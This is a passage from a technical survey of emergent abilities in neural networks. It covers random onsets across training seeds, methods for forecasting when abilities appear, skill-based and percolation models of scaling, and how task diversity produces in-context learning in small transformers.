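The chance of success rises steadily with model size, but the median score jumps from 0 to 90 in one step. A researcher who trained one model per size would see a single clean jump about 54% of the time, at a size that depended on luck. In another 39% of cases, the score would fall at some point as the models grew. Averaging two or three runs helps only a little. With two runs per size, the average can only be 0, 45 or 90, so it still moves in large steps. The average over many runs rises smoothly, but it passes through scores such as 54 that no single run gets.

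The chance of success mostly changed gradually, but Zhao and colleagues found one abrupt change. Single-layer models of any width never solved sums longer than those they had trained on, though they were perfect at the trained lengths. Once the networks had three layers, some runs succeeded. Success therefore required a minimum size, but that minimum was smaller than the size at which most runs succeeded, so someone who trained only one model per size would probably have overestimated it.

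Training hundreds of large language models would be too expensive, so the researchers imitated repeated runs with Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then trained the model on news text mixed with MMLU questions, 80 times for each share of questions. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies of the 500-million-parameter model scored near zero. With 10%, some copies scored near zero and others scored about 25%, the score expected from guessing, or higher. With more than 20%, all of them scored about 25% or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reliably reached that level with 10%.

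A score near zero on a four-option test means that the model did not produce a valid option, so this split largely reflects whether models had learned the answer format. The results on English grammar are harder to dismiss. Small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct rule and a simpler wrong one. On sentences where the two rules gave different answers, three-layer models mostly scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule. In this case, the larger models applied a rule more consistently, whether or not it was correct.

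These results complicate the idea that loss determines ability. Across 80 runs, the ordinary training loss formed a single smooth cluster, although the MMLU results were clearly split. Two models with nearly the same loss may differ in what they can do, at least near a threshold. Du and colleagues had only one run per large model, so they would have been unlikely to notice such a split. But these 80 runs repaired a damaged model rather than training one from scratch, and nobody has run the equivalent experiment with hundreds of large models.

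### Random onsets and attention patterns

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for the change inside the network that accompanies a random onset. Most language models are transformers, which contain many attention heads. Each head determines how strongly the model draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one. These strengths form an attention pattern, which is sparse if only a few earlier tokens matter.

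The experiments used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size and 154 checkpoints per run. The models had to complete a repeated sequence of digits, finish a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, and choose the correct name from two in a sentence. An ability counted as present when the correct token was the model's most probable next token.

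Some of the smaller models never learned the digit task, but all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. When a model learned the task varied with the random seed, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints. Since probability is continuous, exact-match scoring cannot have produced this jump.

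To test whether attention was the cause, the researchers ran the same prompt through the first checkpoint that had the ability and the one just before it. In the earlier checkpoint, they forced one head at a time to use its attention pattern from the later one, then selected the 16 heads for which this most increased the probability of the correct token. Replacing the patterns of all 16 together recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance. The earlier checkpoint could therefore already do much of the remaining computation and mainly lacked the right attention patterns. In the digit task, for example, one head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token that the model should copy.

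This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the attention patterns changed the result. However, the researchers selected the heads for their effect on one prompt, then used the same prompt to show that effect. For the digit task, they also checked how much the important heads overlapped between prompts. In seven runs of the 410-million-parameter model, the overlap averaged 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.05 for random heads, though in one run it was barely above the random level. The time of onset also differed between prompts for the same task. A model may therefore complete one repeated sequence before it can complete another, which doesn't look like the sudden arrival of a general ability to copy.

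Baherwani and colleagues then built artificial tasks in which they knew the correct attention pattern. In one, the model read a row of 16 bits and had to produce a second row. Each new bit depended on whether the number of ones among three particular input bits was odd or even. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped when attention heads learned to attend to the right three positions for a bit. Longer inputs made the patterns harder to learn. With 32 bits, the model had learned almost none beyond the simplest after 10,000 training steps. When the researchers nudged the attention towards the correct positions, the plateaus disappeared.

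Networks with more heads learned faster, which suggests how size could raise the chance of success. The researchers conjecture that each head searches for a useful pattern independently. If each head had, for example, a 5% chance of finding it in time, a model with 8 heads would succeed 34% of the time and one with 32 heads 81% of the time. The chance of success would rise smoothly with size, although each run would either find the pattern or not, which matches what Zhao and colleagues observed.

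Larger networks did not always do better, as deeper networks did worse on the bit task than a single layer. All the Pythia models were far smaller than current systems, and the tasks were elementary. The researchers leave open whether complex abilities in large models start the same way.

### Forecasting with finetuned models

Forecasting is hardest when every available model still scores no better than chance, because there is no trend to extend. Snell and colleagues got around this by finetuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. Finetuned models began to beat chance at a higher loss than models that only saw a few examples in the prompt, and finetuning on more examples made the improvement begin even earlier.

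They used this shift to make forecasts. They took checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model called OpenLLaMA, finetuned each on different numbers of examples, and found the loss threshold for each amount of data. To these results they fitted the formula

η(D) = k(log D)^a + C,

where D is the number of examples and k, a and C are constants. They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result was a forecast of the loss at which a model would acquire the ability without finetuning, which they checked against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

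The forecasts worked up to 4.3 times ahead in training compute on MMLU, 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 times on CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. These leads are short compared with the gap between the two largest GPT-3 models, which differ by a factor of 13 in parameters alone, so even the best of these forecasts might have missed the jump in three-digit addition. Snell and colleagues contrast their results with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which reached 1,000 times ahead but were for tasks on which smaller models had already begun to improve.

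The leads also depend on a generous definition of success, which allows an error of up to 0.1 in the loss. For large models, an error of that size can mean a large error in the predicted number of parameters, as the forecast for LLaMA 2 shows. All three LLaMA 2 models nearly always failed APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The method put the threshold at a loss 0.15 below that of the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. Reaching it was estimated to take a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. There was no larger LLaMA 2 model to check this against.

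The researchers do not know why finetuning moves the threshold. It may speed up a change that further training would have caused anyway, or it may bring out an ability the model already has. They also suspect the method will work less well for AI agents, which must combine many skills.

### Sampling until an answer passes

A model that scores zero on a test may still succeed once in ten thousand attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured such rare successes with a method called PassUntil. The model answers the same question repeatedly until it gives a set number of correct answers, usually one or two. Dividing that number by the number of attempts gives the estimated success rate. With up to 100,000 attempts per question, they found success rates of around 1 in 100,000 in models that an ordinary test would have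 scored at zero.

"Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation" proposes that the success rate rises with the number of parameters N as exp(−cN^(−α)), the same form as the exact-match formula of Schaeffer and colleagues. The paper tests this on two series of models trained on different mixtures of text. It fits the formula to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and uses it to forecast the results of a model with 2.4 billion.

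| Test | Model series | Forecast success rate | Actual success rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 1 | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| Writing code | 2 | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Working out dates | 2 | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Naming films from emoji | 2 | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The first result is very close, but it is the best of four. The forecast was also for a model only 1.6 times larger than the largest one used to make it. Training that model took about 2.6 times as much compute, because the amount of training text grew in proportion to model size.

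The formula failed on a set of eight tasks that required the model to learn unusual patterns from examples in the prompt. On five of them, success rates improved faster and faster as the models grew, so a forecast from the smaller models would have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, even with 100,000 attempts. PassUntil is also unsuited to multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, because lucky guesses outnumber the rare real successes.

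Hu and colleagues show mathematically that multi-step reasoning cannot explain the acceleration if each step follows their formula. The easy steps improve first, and the hardest step then limits performance on the whole task, so progress should slow down. They suggest instead that a network contains several internal mechanisms for the same task, and that one which starts out worse but improves faster eventually takes over. A curve with two mechanisms fitted the data better, but it has twice as many adjustable constants, so the better fit is not strong evidence, and the researchers call their test superficial. If they are right, forecasters would need to know which mechanisms a small model is developing as well as how often it succeeds.

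### Opposed trends on easy and hard questions

A flat average can also hide two trends that cancel out. Wu and Lo sorted the questions in each test by how well models below the threshold had done on them. As training compute increased, performance on the easy questions rose, fell, and then rose again, while performance on the hard questions fell and then rose. The average stayed flat until performance on the easy questions began to rise again.

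Misleading questions may explain the early decline. One MMLU question asks where heat "doesn't flow from" under the second law of thermodynamics. On average, the smaller models gave the correct answer a probability of only 0.18 and gave 0.29 to an option that would be correct without the "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation does worse here than one that guesses. However, sorting the questions by results may create part of the pattern. If smaller models start near chance and drift at random towards right or wrong answers, the sorting will still produce one group that improved and one that got worse.

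The forecasting method built on this pattern, Slice-and-Sandwich, fits separate curves to the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions, extends both beyond the threshold, and averages them. On MMLU, arithmetic and the Persian questions, it predicted the rise better than a single S-shaped curve fitted to the overall accuracy. But Wu and Lo identified each threshold by eye from the full results and used every model below it for the fit. This shows that the method can describe a rise that is about to begin, which is easier than predicting from far below the threshold when the rise will begin. They also chose the types of curve to suit the shapes they had observed, and such curves can be badly wrong when extended far beyond the data.

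Berti and colleagues describe another method, developed in 2024 by Zhang and colleagues, that looks for easier tasks whose scores correlate with an ability that appears later. Like the other methods, it requires someone to name the ability in advance. Finetuning needs training examples of the task, PassUntil needs a way to check each answer, and Slice-and-Sandwich needs a graded set of questions. A developer can use these methods to estimate when a model will start to solve a given kind of programming problem, but not to identify which abilities to look for.

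## How separate skills add up and combine

The forecasting methods above follow one ability at a time, but a language model learns many at once, and its training loss is an average over all of them. This may explain why the loss can fall smoothly while performance on single tasks jumps. The model may learn each skill abruptly, and the many small drops in loss may add up to a smooth curve. Conversely, skills that improve gradually can produce a jump on a task that needs several of them together. Researchers have built small mathematical models of both effects, which can help check how much of a "sudden transition" these effects explain.

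### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from the hypothesis that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or a simple skill such as continuing a sequence of numbers. They assume that a network has either learned a quantum or not, and that it learns the most useful ones first. They also assume that the frequencies follow a power law, so that the k-th most common quantum helps with a share of predictions

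p_k ∝ 1/k^(α+1),

where α is a positive constant.

Suppose that each prediction relies on a single quantum, and that learning it cuts the error on those predictions from b to a. A network that has learned the n most common quanta then has a loss of

L = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …).

The sum in brackets is the share of predictions that rely on something the network has not learned. Replacing the sum with an integral shows that it is roughly proportional to n^(−α), so the loss approaches a along a power law. For α = 1, the shares are:

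| Quanta learned, n | Share of predictions that rely on an unlearned quantum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 10 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.60% |
| 1,000 | 0.061% |

Each tenfold increase in n cuts the remaining error about tenfold, and no single quantum is visible in the curve. The 50th quantum, for example, matters for only about one prediction in 4,100, so learning it barely changes the average error. On those few predictions, however, the error drops suddenly from b to a.

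The number of quanta learned, n, depends on the size of the network and the amount of training data. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the network's size N, which gives the scaling law L = E + A/N^α. If a network must see a fixed number of examples of each quantum to learn it, the rarest quantum it can learn from D examples has a frequency proportional to 1/D. The error above E then falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). With α = 1, ten times as many parameters would cut this error tenfold, but ten times as much data would cut it only about threefold.

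This derivation turns one power law into another, so it does not explain why the frequencies should follow a power law. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) offers a rival model that does not assume one. In that model, a network must cross barriers to learn, and the barrier heights follow an exponential distribution. If the time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height, the waiting times follow a power law. Both models produce the same kind of loss curve, so the curve alone cannot show that a network learns in quanta.

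### Skills with known frequencies

Michaud and colleagues tested their model on an artificial problem called multitask sparse parity, in which they knew every skill and its frequency. Each input was a string of 100 bits with a marker that selected one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask depended on three of the 100 positions, and the network had to decide whether they contained an odd or even number of ones. Parity is a convenient choice because a network that has found only two of the three positions still gets just half the answers right, the same as guessing.

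The researchers trained small networks with one hidden layer. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, sooner for common subtasks, while the average loss followed a power law. The results were noisier when the researchers varied network size than when they varied the amount of data, possibly because the random starting weights influenced which subtasks a network learned. The experiment shows that many separate drops can produce a smooth scaling law when the data have the right structure, but it does not show that ordinary text has that structure.

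It also left a gap between the theory and the way training changes weights. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, narrowed this gap with a simplified network that has every skill built in, so that training only has to turn up each skill's strength. The strength is the product of two parameters, much as a signal in a two-layer network passes through two weights. When one parameter is small, changing the other has little effect, so learning starts slowly and then speeds up. If the strength starts at R₀ and should reach S, its value after training time T is

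R_k = S / (1 + (S/R₀ − 1) × exp(−2η p_k S T)),

where η is the learning rate. This is an S-shaped curve. The time T appears only in the product p_k T, so a skill that is half as common takes twice as long to learn. With α = 0.6, the second most common skill takes three times as long as the first, and the fifth takes 13 times as long.

A real network starts without the skills and has to discover them, so it learns more slowly than the simplified model. To account for this, Nam and colleagues fitted one constant to a two-layer network learning a single skill, which learned at about 1/22 of the simplified model's speed. With that constant, the formula closely matched when a network trained on five skills learned each one. They report an equivalent result for a transformer.

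The methods for language models struggle to forecast skills that a network has not yet begun to learn. This forecast covers such skills, but it requires a complete list of skills and their frequencies, which nobody has for a language model. It also depends on all five skills being equally difficult.

### A proof for shallow networks

Each input in the parity problem involves only one skill, so the skills cannot interfere with one another in Nam and colleagues' simplified network. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) covers a case in which interference is possible. A "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher" network with one hidden layer. Each teacher neuron responds to one direction in the space of inputs, and the strength of the p-th neuron is proportional to p^(−β). Several directions may attract the same student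 neuron, so the researchers had to prove that the student learns them almost independently.

The abruptness comes from the equation for a single neuron. Let m be the squared overlap between a student neuron's direction and the teacher's, where 0 means no match and 1 a perfect one. In the simplest case, while m is small, it grows at a rate of 8am², where a is the strength of the teacher neuron. If m starts at m₀, then

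m(t) = 1 / (1/m₀ − 8at).

The denominator reaches zero at the critical time t = 1/(8am₀), and nearly all the growth in m comes shortly before then. A neuron that starts with m = 0.001 reaches only 0.002 at half the critical time, 0.01 at 90% of it and 0.1 at 99%.

A random starting direction in a space of d dimensions has a squared overlap of around 1/d, so the wait is longer in higher dimensions. Ren and colleagues prove that, as d grows, the time the neuron takes to go from almost no overlap to almost complete overlap becomes a vanishing fraction of the wait. The change gets sharper as the system grows, as in a phase transition, though here the control variable is training time and the system's size is the dimension of its inputs.

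Once the student has learned a direction, the matching part of the error disappears and stops influencing the other neurons. The loss therefore falls in steps, which look like a smooth curve when there are many of them. It falls with training time t as t^(−(2β−1)/β) until the student runs out of neurons. With β = 0.8, ten times as much training cuts the loss about 5.6-fold. In a simulation with 1,024 teacher neurons, the loss fell with computing power at roughly the predicted rate.

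Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, insists on separating theorems from proof sketches and informal claims. By that standard, Ren and colleagues prove a theorem about learning in a network, while Michaud and colleagues derive a scaling law from a hypothesis. The theorem requires Gaussian noise as input, teacher directions at right angles to one another, and far fewer directions than dimensions. Text is very different from Gaussian noise, and the skills it requires overlap.

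### Looking for quanta in a language model

Michaud and colleagues also looked for quanta in the Pythia models by measuring how the loss on individual tokens changed with model size. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They call the first group monogenic and the second polygenic, after traits that depend on one gene or on many.

The polygenic category makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a sum of enough small jumps can fit any smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that it may be simpler to treat learning as smooth. They also note that the sharp drops could be noise, because they trained only one model of each size. Repeated training runs by Zhao, Qin and colleagues lend some support to this concern.

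To identify quanta, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those for which further training would adjust the weights in a similar way. Many of the groups made sense. In one, for example, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers. If the sizes of the groups reflect how often the model uses each quantum, Pythia's scaling law implies that they should fall off with an exponent of about 1.08. The measured exponent was 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so it is compatible with the predicted value but also with many others. The method also assumes that each token depends on only one quantum, which the researchers consider unrealistic.

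### Tasks that need several skills at once

A model's performance on a task can jump even when each skill the task requires improves gradually. Suppose a model must answer a physics question in French. It has to read French, choose the right formula, convert the units, do the arithmetic and write an answer. If it succeeds at each of these five skills with probability p, and the failures are independent, it answers correctly with probability p^5. This is the same formula as for exact scoring, with skills in place of tokens.

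| Success rate on each skill, p | Task needing 2 skills | Task needing 5 skills | Task needing 10 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Success on the physics question rises by 0.14 as p goes from 0.50 to 0.70, and by 0.42 as p goes from 0.70 to 0.90. Giving partial credit for correct tokens may not smooth this curve, because a model that picks the wrong formula can get the entire answer wrong. But someone who tested the five skills separately could predict the rise.

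The formula is misleading when the skills are unequal. A model with four skills at 0.99 and one at 0.20 succeeds only 19% of the time, so its progress depends almost entirely on the weakest skill. In the quantization model, where a network either has a skill or lacks it, the network can solve the physics question once it learns the rarest of the five skills. Michaud and colleagues suggest that scores rise abruptly when a task relies on one skill or on several with similar frequencies, and gradually when the frequencies are far apart.

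Experiments by Okawa and colleagues (2023) support the idea that combining skills can cause sudden gains. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2025) describes the effect as multiplicative, meaning that a network cannot do well on a composite task until it has the component abilities, and then it improves suddenly. The paper adds that a 2024 follow-up by Park and colleagues found similar curves with continuous metrics, which makes exact scoring an unlikely cause of the sudden gains.

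Arora and Goyal (2023) argue that scaling makes a model more competent at combinations of skills. They assume that predicting a piece of text requires several skills together, drawn from an underlying set. The table gives a simple illustration of how scale could help. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the failure rate on each skill, so the model handles ten-skill tasks about as well as it used to handle five-skill tasks.

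Combining skills matters for generality because there are far more combinations than skills. A thousand skills form about 500,000 pairs and more than a thousand trillion sets of six, so no training text could include an example of every set. A model that handled most of them would be able to do many things that its training text never showed. However, having the separate skills is enough only if each one works equally well alongside any of the others. A model may be able to read French and do arithmetic separately but fail to do both at once, in which case combining them is a further skill it has to learn.

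### A graph of words that belong together

The percolation model from Lubana and colleagues deals with one kind of new combination. They also define emergence more strictly than the 2022 definition does. They call an ability emergent only if performance jumps on several tasks at once and, at that point, the network learns a regularity in the data that those tasks share.

To look for this, they invented a formal language, a set of strings generated by exact rules. A grammar fixed the order of subjects, verbs, adjectives and other parts of speech. Type constraints restricted which words could go together, so a man could be tall and walk, but a telephone could not walk. The main version had 900 entities (the subjects and objects) and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. Any entity could validly have any property in its class, but the training data linked each entity to only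 15% of those properties. A small transformer learned to generate valid sentences, unscramble shuffled ones, and write sentences that contained given words.

Training went through three phases. The network learned the grammar within about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects fit together, and soon afterwards it improved sharply at unscrambling and at writing with given words. At around 10,000 steps, it began to learn, more gradually, which descriptive properties fit which entities. The loss on the tasks also dropped as the phases changed, so the scoring did not create the jumps. These results show several tasks improving together because they depend on the same component.

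The third phase also involved generalisation. The researchers estimated that a network that only remembered the pairs it had seen would have got about 15% of the descriptive properties right at the start of this phase, and 20% at best. The trained network later reached 30–35%, so it must have accepted valid pairs that were not in its training data.

Lubana and colleagues explain this with a bipartite graph, which has two kinds of node and links only between nodes of different kinds. Here the nodes are entities and properties, and a link means that the pair has appeared together in the network's training so far. Suppose the network has been trained on sentences in which a woman eats, a student eats and a student jumps. The path from "woman" to "eat" to "student" to "jump" suggests that a woman can jump too, although none of the sentences included a woman jumping. As training adds links, small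 clusters merge, and eventually most of the entities and properties in a class belong to one large cluster.

The critical point follows from a short calculation. Let E be the number of entities, K the number of properties, and p the share of possible links that are present. A link to a property leads on to about pE other entities, and each of those leads to about pK other properties. Each round trip therefore multiplies the number of properties within reach by p²EK. A giant cluster forms when this factor passes 1, at

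p = 1/√(EK),

which corresponds to about √(EK) links. This is the bipartite counterpart of the threshold of one link per node in a random graph.

If training adds links at a steady rate, the third phase should begin after a number of steps proportional to √K, where K is the number of descriptive properties. The researchers trained networks with K from 14,800 to 38,800. As predicted, the phase took about 1.6 times as many steps to begin at the top of this range as at the bottom. When the networks learned the grammar and the verb rules did not depend on K, as expected. But the number of steps they needed to learn to unscramble descriptive sentences grew in proportion to K^1.5, or about 4.2-fold over this range, which the researchers do not explain. Evidently the networks had to learn both which words belong together and how to use that knowledge to unscramble sentences.

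The agreement with √K is encouraging, but K varied less than threefold and the evidence is how well the rescaled curves line up, so a slightly different exponent might fit about as well. The formula also predicts the time of onset poorly. With ten classes, the threshold is about 400 links per class, or 4,000 in total. Each training step used 128 sentences, about a quarter of them descriptive, so the network would have seen 4,000 pairs after roughly 130 steps, long before step 10,000. Lubana and colleagues assume elsewhere that a network needs at least four repetitions to remember a pair. That could account for much of the difference, but the formula doesn't include repetition, and adding it might change the predicted exponent.

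The threshold for the graph is a mathematical result, but the claim that a transformer learns by following chains through such a graph is an analogy, and Lubana and colleagues present it as one. Zhao's monograph argues that a useful toy model should predict a curve as well as offer an analogy, and this one does predict how the onset moves. Zhao also calls for interventions inside the network, such as removing a component to see whether the ability disappears, but the test with different values of K changed only the data. Still, the model defines what its nodes and links represent, which most comparisons between language models and random graphs do not.

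### What a fixed set of skills can explain

These models differ in how fully they account for many tasks improving together. In the models of Michaud, Nam and Ren, each skill contributes to the loss separately, so two tasks improve at the same time only if they use the same skill or their skills happen to have similar frequencies. Michaud and colleagues note that it may be more realistic to arrange skills in a hierarchy, with some depending on others. Learning a basic skill could then enable progress on many tasks at once, but their model doesn't include such a hierarchy.

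The result from Lubana and colleagues comes closer to generality, because one shared component improves several tasks and lets the network accept pairs it has never seen. Such a component would also make scores on different tests rise together, so a general factor in the scores could reflect one widely useful skill, such as grammar, rather than an ability to learn new tasks. The network can accept new pairs only from classes that the training data already connect. If two clusters have no link, longer training will not create a chain of inference from one to the other. The experiment also does not test whether the network could learn a fourth task, because it practised all three of its tasks during training.

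In *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026) propose a more ambitious theory that does not use separate skills. They identify emergent intelligence with how a model behaves as its data, size and training steps all grow without limit, and say it occurs only if performance approaches a definite value. A deep network is a stack of similar blocks, and they report a proof of when an infinitely deep stack has a well-defined limit. Beyond some depth, no block may increase the distance between two inputs, and the blocks must approach a fixed operation quickly enough. By their account, GPT-2's architecture meets these conditions and GPT-1's does not.

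The proof, even if correct, is about the stability of very deep networks, and its link to intelligence comes from the definition. Performance could settle at a poor level, or at a good level on only a few tasks. A developer also cannot predict from the existence of a limit at what size a particular ability will appear, or whether others will appear with it.

Skill-based models address when an ability appears, but researchers must fix the list of skills before training starts. In the parity problem, the researchers chose the three relevant bits for each subtask at random. Mastering all 500 subtasks therefore gives a network no information about which three bits would matter in a 501st.

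## From memorising known tasks to learning new ones

A network could work out which three bits matter in a 501st parity subtask if its input included solved examples and it had learned how to use them. That would be in-context learning. In two experiments, small transformers acquired a form of it as researchers increased task diversity, the number of distinct tasks in the training data. These experiments are probably the closest researchers have come to watching a narrow system become more general under controlled conditions.

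### Thousands of tasks from one set of images

For *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) needed far more tasks than any existing collection offers, so they made them from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. To make a task, they multiplied every image by the same matrix of random numbers, which scrambles the pixels, and then shuffled the ten labels. A scrambled 3 might have the label 7 in one task and the label 0 in another. There are about 3.6 million ways to shuffle ten labels, and each can be combined with a new random matrix, so unseen tasks never run out.

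The transformer received a sequence of 100 images from one task and predicted each label before seeing it. After each prediction, the correct label became part of the input. The network's weights stay fixed during the test, so if accuracy improves along the sequence, the network must be using the earlier examples.

As a control, the researchers trained an ordinary network that saw a single image and no labelled examples, so it had to store every task in its weights. The number of tasks it could handle grew in proportion to its size. It failed on unseen tasks, as any such network must, because one scrambled image gives no clue to how the labels were shuffled. The control therefore shows how much capacity memorising takes. Transformers above a certain size could handle a seemingly unlimited number of tasks, including unseen ones, but only when trained on at least 8,192 tasks.

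### Memorisation, identification and learning

Kirsch and colleagues distinguished three phases by comparing accuracy at the beginning and end of a sequence.

| Phase | Number of training tasks | Tasks from the training data | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Small | Accurate from the first image, so examples add nothing | No improvement with examples |
| Task identification | Intermediate | Accuracy improves with examples | No improvement with examples |
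| General learning | Large | Accuracy improves with examples | Accuracy improves with examples |

During task identification, the network uses the examples to identify which of its known tasks they come from, then applies what it has stored. Someone who tested it only on training tasks would see it improve with examples and might conclude that it could learn anything. Krakauer and colleagues ask whether the input to a language model creates something new or activates a skill from training. The researchers can answer that question clearly for this network because they know exactly which tasks it was trained on.

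The change from identification to general learning was abrupt in individual networks. The researchers trained 32 networks on each of several numbers of tasks, varying only the random seed, and nearly all of them either memorised or generalised. Below about 6,000 tasks, they all memorised. From that point some generalised, and with still more tasks they all did. These networks were narrower than the researchers' standard one, so the figure of 8,192 is specific to the set-up. The transition was also noticeably smoother when the researchers made the tasks from pictures of clothing. Zhao, Qin and colleagues later found a similar split in networks that learned addition.

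How suddenly a network improved depended on the training method. In a typical run, the loss hardly changed for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. More tasks made this plateau longer, and some networks were still on it when training ended after 50,000 steps. But when the researchers used the same label order for part of every batch, the plateau disappeared and the network moved smoothly from memorising to learning. They suspect that ordinary text also contains easy patterns that a network can memorise first.

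The number of parameters was a poor predictor of how well different types of network learned from examples, and the size of the network's working memory was a better one. Working memory here means how much information about earlier examples the network can use when it makes a prediction. A recurrent network has to compress everything it has seen into a summary of fixed size, while a transformer can access every earlier example. A developer could therefore add many parameters to a recurrent network without making it much better at learning new tasks.

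### Accuracy on unfamiliar images

To find out how well the learned method generalises, Kirsch and colleagues trained transformers on tasks made from MNIST and tested them on other image datasets. The network received 99 labelled examples and had to assign the 100th image to one of ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. For comparison, they trained a simple classifier from scratch on the same examples.

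| Images | Transformer | Classifier trained on the same examples |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 73.7% | 70.3% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 62.2% | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 53.4% | 37.9% |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR10) | 19.4% | 14.8% |
| House numbers in photographs (SVHN) | 14.6% | 10.2% |

The results for clothing and Japanese characters are impressive for a network trained only on digits. On the two sets of photographs, the network did little better than guessing. The classifier did even worse, which suggests that 99 examples are too few for any method that starts without knowledge of photographs. However, the classifier was a weak baseline because it had no hidden layers and used each example only once. An earlier design with built-in constraints that favour learning over memorising beat the transformer on all five sets, though it reached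 only 24.1% on CIFAR10.

Accuracy on CIFAR10 rose to about 45% when the researchers first passed the images through a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The transformer still learned from MNIST alone how to use examples, but the knowledge of what photographs look like came from ImageNet. A learning method can therefore apply widely and still be of little use in a field where the system lacks background knowledge.

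### Two ways to solve a regression problem

With images, nobody can calculate the best possible answer. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, chose a problem where they could. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. An input x is another list of eight numbers, and the output is

y = w·x + noise,

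where w·x means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The transformer sees up to 16 inputs with their outputs and has to predict each output in turn. The training data used only M different values of w, which the researchers had drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution. For the test, they drew new values from the same distribution.

They compared the transformer with two formulas. The first is the best possible method if w is always one of the M training tasks. It averages the known tasks, giving most weight to those that fit the examples:

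ŵ = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_M w_M, with p_i ∝ exp(−(sum of squared errors of w_i on the examples) / 2σ²).

Here ŵ is the estimate of w, the weights p_i add up to 1, and σ² is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25. The second formula is ridge regression, the best method if w can be any value from the bell-shaped distribution:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

X contains the example inputs, one per row, y contains their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The training tasks do not appear in this formula.

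In one dimension, w is the slope of a line. Suppose the training tasks had slopes of 1 and −1, and a new task has a slope of 2. After one example with x = 1 and y = 2, the memorising formula puts nearly all its weight on the closer known slope and estimates 1, while ridge regression estimates 1.6. After four such examples, ridge regression estimates 1.88, but the memorising formula still estimates 1, and more examples will not change that.

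The transformer is trained to be accurate on the M known tasks, where the memorising formula is optimal. A transformer that behaves like ridge regression therefore does slightly worse on its training objective than the memorising formula would, but much better on new tasks.

### Evidence for a threshold

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's accuracy closely matched that of the memorising formula. With more tasks, its accuracy gradually approached that of ridge regression, and it eventually solved new tasks almost as well as possible. The change looks smooth, so the evidence for a threshold has to come from elsewhere.

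Raventós and colleagues looked for the transition by giving the network two and four times as many training sequences without adding any tasks. More practice on the same tasks should make a network better at memorising them, and with 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, the network did become less like ridge regression. With 32,768 tasks or more, the extra practice made it more like ridge regression. The effect reversed between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks whether they increased the batch size or doubled the number of training steps. Too little repetition doesn't obviously explain the reversal, because even in the shortest of these runs the network saw each of the 32,768 tasks about 3,900 times.

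This result is much closer to a physicist's phase transition than the 2022 graphs are. The control variable is a single number, M, and the order parameter can be the distance between the network's predictions and those of ridge regression. The amount of practice per task takes the place of system size. If more practice pushes networks in opposite directions on either side of the threshold, the crossover must get steeper. Extrapolating from a fourfold increase in data, the researchers expect it to become perfectly sharp with unlimited practice.

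They also checked whether networks above the threshold would start memorising if training lasted longer. They trained a smaller network, whose threshold lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, for 2 million steps. With few tasks, it first approached ridge regression and then turned back towards memorising. Quadrupling the number of tasks roughly doubled the time before it turned back. With more than 1,024 tasks, this pattern no longer held, and the network was still approaching ridge regression when training ended. The change came at somewhat fewer tasks than the other test had indicated, so the threshold is only approximate.

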